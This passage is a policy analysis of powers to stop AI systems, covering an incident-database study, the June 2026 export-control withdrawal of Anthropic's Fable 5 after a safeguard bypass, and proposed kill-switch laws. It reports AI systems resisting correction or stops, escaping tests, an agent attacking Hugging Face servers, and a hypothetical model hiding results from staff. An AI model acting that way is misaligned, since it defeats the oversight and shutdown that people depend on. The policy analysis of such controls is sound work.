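In 972 incidents, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. This count uses a strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawals made after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez still recorded no stop. A high figure is also to be expected because the database covers things that went wrong, and a developer that quietly prevents a harm seldom makes the news.

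Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies stopped 76 by their own decision, government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers 34. Automatic or built-in technical stops, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the other 32. This supports Perez's view that stopping a system depends more on institutions than on kill switches.

Perez found that in 340 of the incidents in which nobody stopped the system, someone had the means to do so. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he found that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Switching it off would have been technically simple, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

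The result reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases, and authority in five. The pattern was similar for physical harms, where technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in 13. For agentic systems, a law that lets an official order a stop may achieve little unless another law requires companies to build the technology to carry it out.

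Building a way to stop an AI agent is harder than building one for a chatbot. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and none of the laws he surveyed provides for a halt at several of them at once. Even a complete halt would not undo messages the agent had sent or payments it had made.

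The agentic result rests on little evidence about the agents frontier developers are now building. Of the 30 cases of missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. A car that fails to detect a lorry in time is a different problem from a model that tries to escape its test environment. The two AI models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, and Perez did not plan this comparison in advance.

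A more serious weakness, which Perez acknowledges, is that the main finding on authority depends heavily on how harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, is classified. One of his rules counted this harm as a case of missing authority because victims mainly lacked a legal right to have the material removed, including across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, authority would still be missing about twice as often as technology (257 to 126). But if they counted as technical failures, because nobody can reliably filter out such content beforehand, technology would be missing more often (375 to 257).

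He also checked 24 of the harder cases where both models had agreed and changed the answer in five, so agreement between the models does not guarantee that they were right.

Few of the incidents in the database were catastrophic. It includes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but most entries involve deepfakes, defamation, misinformation or biased decisions. Even fewer incidents, only two of 1,213, involved a system that resisted a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

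## Can the US government stop a model today?

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. It relied on export controls because Congress has passed no law that lets an official halt an AI model over catastrophic risk. Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. The main state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but do not let any official order a stop.

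### A voluntary order

The Trump administration briefly considered a stricter approach. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to an early Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws in software. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then spoke of a process to ensure that such models were "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

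Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

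The order gives officials no new way to block a release if the tests reveal a serious danger. Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, agencies keep their powers under other laws, so the order did not prevent the Commerce Department from acting against Anthropic ten days later.

The tests also cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted shutdown, would not become a covered model for that reason.

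Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August but planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that they had still not published it on 10 September, so outsiders could not tell whether a participating company had agreed to delay a release if a test went badly.

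### How New York dropped its ban

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to halt development at some threshold and the company continues anyway, California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. A voluntary commitment to halt therefore has some legal force, but the company writes it and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The fine is also small for the companies this duty covers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

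New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have first judged whether a risk was unreasonable, but the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court and sought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation.

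Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. A requirement for outside audits also met fierce opposition, and under the final version developers only have to disclose whether they used one, according to CSIS. Developers still have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. These duties begin on 1 January 2027.

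The dropped ban would have given New York a legal standard, though a vague one, for keeping a dangerous model off the market. Under the amended act, a developer can disclose a serious risk and release the model anyway, unless its own framework forbids it. CSIS similarly found that the most demanding of other state proposals failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law. None of the newer bills it compared from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes the shutdown duty from California's vetoed SB 1047.

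### When agencies must stop using AI

The federal government has a firmer rule for the AI it uses itself. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. It sets requirements for high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to important services.

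Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop that use until it does. For example, a benefits office that had never assessed the impact of its claims software would have to switch the software off until it had completed an assessment.

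An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, which include some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI. It also has no effect on a developer's other customers, so a company could keep selling a model and training its successor after an agency stopped using it.

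### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before the launch and had received the government's approval to release it.

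Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the filters. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

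Accounts of the next day differ. An official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

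Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks ended on 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The fix was a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, share information about serious bypasses and provide computing power for joint research.

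### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He wrote that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Sacks considered a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable plainly serious. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

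Anthropic's own warnings strengthened this argument. The company had held back the earlier Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was safe for the public only if its filters worked. When a credible tester bypassed those filters and the NSA took the problem seriously, officials had reason to act before criminals or foreign spies could do so too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access or moving to fix the problem.

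A suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos also contributed to the decision, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this suspicion when the two discussed the bypass.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

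Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. No tester had found a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do this too. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

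Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. It warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied across the industry. The company objected that the order followed no process set out in statute.

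Anthropic compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could do. The public evidence favours the company on this point, because anyone with access to those models can repeat the comparison. The government also worried about what else might get through the safeguards. Anthropic's tests cannot settle that, and the company itself expected someone to find a universal bypass eventually. The NSA may also have seen evidence that it could not publish. The dispute was therefore partly about risk tolerance, specifically whether to withdraw a powerful model when its safeguards first fail or wait until a failure unlocks something that other models cannot do.

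### Is using a model an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

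The Commerce Department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. When someone uses a model online, its weights stay on the developer's servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had published three advisory opinions on similar cases, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies took to mean that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

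Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that access could be a way of transferring the technology, since a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exclude finished software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

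The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he noted that export law also covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as such information. But to ban all foreign use on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

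An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added restrictions on supplying computing power to companies based in certain countries, including through overseas data centres. The rule also formally rescinded a never-enforced Biden-era regulation that had extended export controls to model weights.

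### A request that was hard to refuse

The government delayed another model that month without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, apparently OpenAI, calling this a "short-term step" towards wider access. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

Perez explains that the government's formal leverage came from voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024. OpenAI could in principle have refused. But two weeks earlier, the government had shown it was willing to restrict a model when a developer did not do as it asked.

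When asked in July what would happen if another company did not come forward voluntarily, Kessler said developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order creates no licensing system, but a developer that ignores its voluntary process now risks an export control. A person familiar with the June directive had already described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

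### The June stop in six parts

| Part | The June directive | Had a law or published rule settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A demonstrated bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | No specific trigger for AI models |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and an NSA review | No standard for how much was enough |
| Decider | The Commerce Secretary, reportedly with the president's agreement | Yes, if export law covers access to a model |
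| What stops | Foreign nationals' use of both models; in practice, everyone's | Exports, but remote use is disputed |
| Restart condition | A licence, or an end to the controls | No test for when a model is safe enough |
| Penalty | Civil and criminal penalties | Yes, under export law |

A government can stop a model quickly without a law written for AI, provided the company complies. Anthropic withdrew the models little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, whereas an evaluation under the EU's AI Act could take weeks. That speed could have prevented serious harm if the bypass had made a major cyberattack possible.

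Without a defined trigger, it is hard to predict when the government will stop another model. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and that any model that did would have to go through the administration, but did not say how to measure that level. Another developer could not tell whether the government had stopped the model because of its abilities, the failure of its safeguards or both.

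No one outside the process could check the evidence, which made it harder for the government to answer claims of retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any link between the two disputes, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler testified that this kind of letter did not require the same review. Anthropic could have challenged a published standard, and the government could have cited one in its defence.

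Because there was no restart condition, the two sides had to negotiate one. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials initially insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for current models. They eventually accepted a filter that blocked one known technique almost all the time, along with Anthropic's promises to cooperate more closely. It is unclear how much of the decision was due to the new safety evidence and how much to the promises.

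*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the government's reliance on emergency export controls and private pressure, and argues that it also needs milder options. If someone found a narrow way to bypass a model's safeguards, for example, officials could require a new filter within a few days while the model stayed online, and order its withdrawal only if the company missed the deadline.

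Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It proposes scoring a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could use such a scale to decide how to respond, withdrawing the model if the score is high and having it repaired if the score is low. It would need its own testers to assign the scores, since developers benefit from low ones.

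Even a clearer version of the June directive could not stop much of frontier development. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, so a developer whose staff and users were all American could have continued to train, use and sell the same model. The controls also weren't designed for a model that causes harm by itself during an internal test, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face a month after the directive.

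## What halting powers are proposed in the United States?

Several bills and drafts would let American officials order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a frontier model because it is too dangerous. None had become law by 8 December 2026. They differ most in timing. Some would allow an order only after an incident and others before a release, while the newest Californian bills would also cover research inside the company.

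### The bill Newsom vetoed

California came close to enacting a halt provision in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing such a model, or using it except to train and evaluate it, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

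The ban did not cover training, but the bill also required that, before training a model, developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and any modified versions under their control. They also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's training runs and models, which would have provided a second way to stop a model if the developer failed to act.

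SB 1047 would have required a developer to describe in a written safety protocol when it would carry out a shutdown. The bill set no condition for restarting. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

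Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that Anthropic was behind many of the final amendments. He considered several of them clear improvements, but thought a few compromises made to meet objections weakened the bill's protections. For example, the amended bill no longer allowed the state to collect fines for careless safety practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it might give the public "a false sense of security" because it selected models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

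Newsom's point about small models is a reason to supplement the cost threshold with a test of dangerous abilities, which SB 1047 lacked. His point about where models are used is less persuasive for catastrophic risk. A developer sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to people writing birthday cards, and if the model can help design a pathogen, it can do so in either setting.

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the kill switch he had rejected (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A governor can direct agencies this way, but a general shutdown duty for private developers would probably need a statute. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, also supports new measures (Focal News, 2026, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety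 Bills*). He will decide whether to sign any bill that passes in 2027.

### A shutdown order after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create a federal shutdown power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test.

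Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Combining the two provisions avoids a weakness in Korea's law, which lets agencies order an emergency shutdown but does not require companies to build the means to carry it out. Throttling would also let officials slow a system that hospitals or banks depend on without cutting it off.

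According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, an order would follow either a loss of control or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. New York defines critical harm using much higher thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Even so, an order that depends on a death toll would come late for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

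The loss-of-control trigger could apply earlier. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. An agent that broke into another company's servers would seem to qualify even if nobody was hurt. A model that showed in a test that it could design a virus would probably not qualify, because it would have done what the testers asked. The Homeland Security Secretary might therefore have no power over a model whose danger was well documented but had not yet led to an incident.

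Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders against a "deployed" model that causes catastrophic harm. If "deployed" excludes models under test, the act might not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that also meets a training-compute threshold, so it could exclude a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much.

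A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the penalties for 25 days of defiance could equal the model's annual revenue. By comparison, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

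### Blocking a model before release

Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced AI models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are leading the talks. They had not published a text by 14 September, and Stan's account is based on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

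The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators have debated letting the Commerce Secretary ask a company for proof that it is taking reasonable steps. This would help officials learn of a danger before deciding whether to block a release. Without this power, the duty of care would mostly matter afterwards, when a court judged whether the developer had been careful enough.

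Cruz has said the talks concern biological and nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those, the government could not use the new power against a model for deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown. Klobuchar wants any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who would run those tests was still in dispute in September.

Who tests a model matters less if the findings have no legal effect, because the company can release the model even after an evaluator warns that it is dangerous. A government with the power to block a release may still depend on the company's own tests if it has no evaluators. The most protective arrangement combines independent testing with an official who must act on the results.

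Legislators also have to decide whether a company may proceed if the government misses its deadline. American drug law allows this for clinical trials but not for sales. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

Suppose the government has 30 days to examine a frontier model, and on the last day its testers still can't tell whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. If the law only lets officials block a model they have found unsafe, the company can release it. A developer may even improve its chances of release by answering the testers' questions slowly. Under a licensing system, the model would have to wait for approval, which protects the public when testing is unfinished but also lets slow officials delay a company's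 release.

A compromise would let officials extend the deadline once if they explained in writing what they still needed to know. Meanwhile, the company could offer the model to a small group of vetted users. Days the company spent withholding information would not count towards the deadline.

### Stopping work inside the company

Blocking the release of a dangerous model does not stop a company from using it for its own research. California legislators addressed this when they introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026. Much of their concern is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build future AI models, could make progress too fast for people to oversee.

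The ASSURE Act (AB 1), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before both internal use and release. It would let the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) issue emergency orders, including ones to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bill would therefore cover more stages of a model's development and use than either the Kill Switch Act or the Senate draft.

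AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), defines these as developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. According to the summary, Cal OES, not the evaluators, could issue orders. An evaluator who found a serious problem would have to persuade the office to act, but the office would have a source of information other than the company.

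The bill would give developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and would widen the definition of an incident. These reports matter because an office can only order someone to contain an incident it knows about. Bauer-Kahan points out that it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face, and that much of what the public knows about the year's loss-of-control incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

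The Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), by State Senator Josh Becker, would slow research before an emergency. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and someone independent would verify the figures. Cal OES could then:

- limit the computing power that goes into frontier research and development
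- delay or limit a company's internal use of models that automate AI research
- require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks.

California's SB 27 would cap computing power for self-improving AI at the five fastest-moving laboratories, and Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as one that may also allow absolute limits on how far capabilities can advance. A strict enough limit would stop some research, so SB 27 is partly a halt provision and partly a way to slow research down.

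A cap on the share of computing power used for research does not limit the total amount. If a laboratory has one million chips and may use half of them for research, it can double the number it uses for research by buying another million, unless Cal OES lowers the percentage. The laboratory might also relabel some of its work. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so a laboratory could count the same project as either risk reduction or research. Independent checks on the monthly reports would work only if the state defined these categories precisely.

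### Bans on a whole class of AI

Two of the proposals are moratoriums. Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A regulator would need to be able to recognise a system approaching this level before anyone finished building it. Because the ban would be permanent, Congress would have to change the law to allow a superintelligent system, even if there were evidence that the system was aligned.

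In California, SB 11 would impose what Mowshowitz calls an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package state senators presented on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. A temporary moratorium needs either an end date or a test for lifting it. An end date could arrive before anyone had solved the safety problem, while a test would need to specify what developers had to demonstrate and who would judge it.

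| Proposal | Trigger | Decider | What stops | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer first, then a court | Release and most internal use | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Loss of control, or unintended conduct with 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Operation of the model, in whole or part | Introduced in July 2026 |
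| Senate draft | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Government, with a challenge in court | Release | In negotiation; no text by mid-September |
| Sanders bill (Senate) | Superintelligence | Congress, through the ban | Superintelligent AI | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| AB 1 (California) | An emergency, such as a critical safety incident | Cal OES | Training, use or release | Introduced in December 2026 |
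| SB 27 (California) | Capabilities outpacing safety | Cal OES | Some research and internal use | Introduced in December 2026 |
| SB 11 (California) | Self-improving AI | Legislature, through the moratorium | Self-improving AI | Introduced in December 2026 |

The proposals would treat the same danger differently. For example, a large Californian developer might have an unreleased model that does much of its AI research, and a test might show the model hiding some results from staff. The Senate's power to block a release would not help, because the company isn't releasing anything. The Kill Switch Act might not apply until the model took a risky action outside the test. Under AB 1, the company should have assessed the model before using it, and an embedded evaluator could alert Cal OES, which could suspend the model if it considered the situation an emergency. SB 27 could delay the model's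 use in research or limit its computing power. SB 11's moratorium could stop the research even if the test had found nothing wrong.

A suspension also needs a way to end, and the June directive left the terms of Fable 5's return to negotiation. SB 27's quarterly adjustments would give Cal OES regular opportunities to relax a limit, but they would not by themselves establish what a company had to prove.

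### Could Congress override California?

The Great American AI Act could prevent California's bills from taking effect. This discussion draft comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It would set up a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Newsweek, it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

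An order to suspend training would be the part of AB 1 most vulnerable to a federal override, since training is plainly development. California might argue that limiting the release of a finished model is different from regulating development, though a developer would probably dispute this. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would give the federal government the power to block models.

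*No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, published by R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that Congress should act to protect interstate commerce and national priorities in AI. Otherwise, it says, companies would face different rules in each state, and a large state such as California could in effect set policy for people who have no vote there. The paper approvingly describes a letter from OpenAI to Governor Newsom proposing that companies follow national and global guidelines while Congress worked out a uniform approach.

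Supporters of state action reply that Congress has not done this work. Irene Liu, the executive director of Stanford Law School's AI Initiative, told Focal News that California feels a need to regulate "especially because the federal government is not taking any steps". According to CSIS, the federal government has also opposed state rules on frontier AI because it worries about overregulation. If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal halting power, the country would have less protection than if Congress had done nothing.

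Making California's SB 53 the national standard would not be enough either. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the law sets no minimum for a company's safety commitments. A developer could declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it does not think the risk is important. ARI also warns that without outside verification, the state might catch only the most egregious violations.

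The timing of an override matters because some supporters of the Californian bills expect dangerous capabilities soon. Thomas Woodside co-founded Secure AI Project, which is a sponsor of AB 1 and SB 27. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty. If Congress enacted the three-year override early that year, it would last into 2030. Legislators who want national rules but share Woodside's worry could delay the override until a federal agency was ready to use an equivalent power.

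### Objections and replies

Developers and investors complained that SB 1047 would burden the industry and that its shutdown duty would make it impossible to publish open models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". The $100 million threshold excluded smaller developers, and the risk assessments resembled work that the large companies said they already did. The shutdown duty applied only to models a developer controlled, so it did not cover copies of open models that other people had downloaded.

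This reply deals with the cost of preparing for a halt better than with the cost of the halt itself. A company that has to withdraw its main product may lose customers for good, and businesses that built on the model will suffer too. These losses may be small compared with the harm avoided if the danger is real, but in a false alarm the company bears them because of someone else's mistake. Powers to throttle a system or demand a quick repair would reduce the losses from such mistakes.

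Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 lowers the threshold for a frontier model from SB 53's 10^26 operations of training computation to 10^25, which would cover more models. This partly answers Newsom's old objection that smaller models can be dangerous. The strictest duties would still apply only to developers with large research budgets.

An agency without AI expertise may order the wrong thing, or rely on the company to tell it what to do. Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under SB 27, it would have to judge every three months how much research the world's leading AI laboratories could safely do. The Department of Homeland Security would face a similar problem if it had to understand an AI agent while the agent was moving between servers.

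AB 1 would give the state its own evaluators and, according to Mowshowitz, includes a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. The Kill Switch Act would involve the Commerce Department, which already has AI testers. Both arrangements would need money and staff, and the laboratories want to hire the same people, as the European Commission's AI Office has found. A legislature could phase in the powers, starting with reporting and evaluation, but the most important ones might then arrive too late.

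An official who can shut down a model can abuse that power by threatening a company that has offended the government. This concern is more than theoretical because the June directive against Anthropic came while the company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security, and requiring the secretary to consult two other members of the administration would do little to restrain a president who wanted to punish a company.

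The Senate draft allows challenges to a halt order in federal court. A court can check whether officials had evidence and followed the law, but a case might take months, and a frontier model can be out of date by then. An order that expired after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it would be harder to misuse. A statute with published conditions for a halt would also be safer than relying on export law, as the government does now.

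Mowshowitz expects critics to call the Californian bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. He replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. SB 27 fits his argument, because capping the five fastest-moving laboratories would give the sixth a chance to catch up. That might create a different problem if the sixth were less careful, although Cal OES could presumably cap it too once it was among the five fastest.

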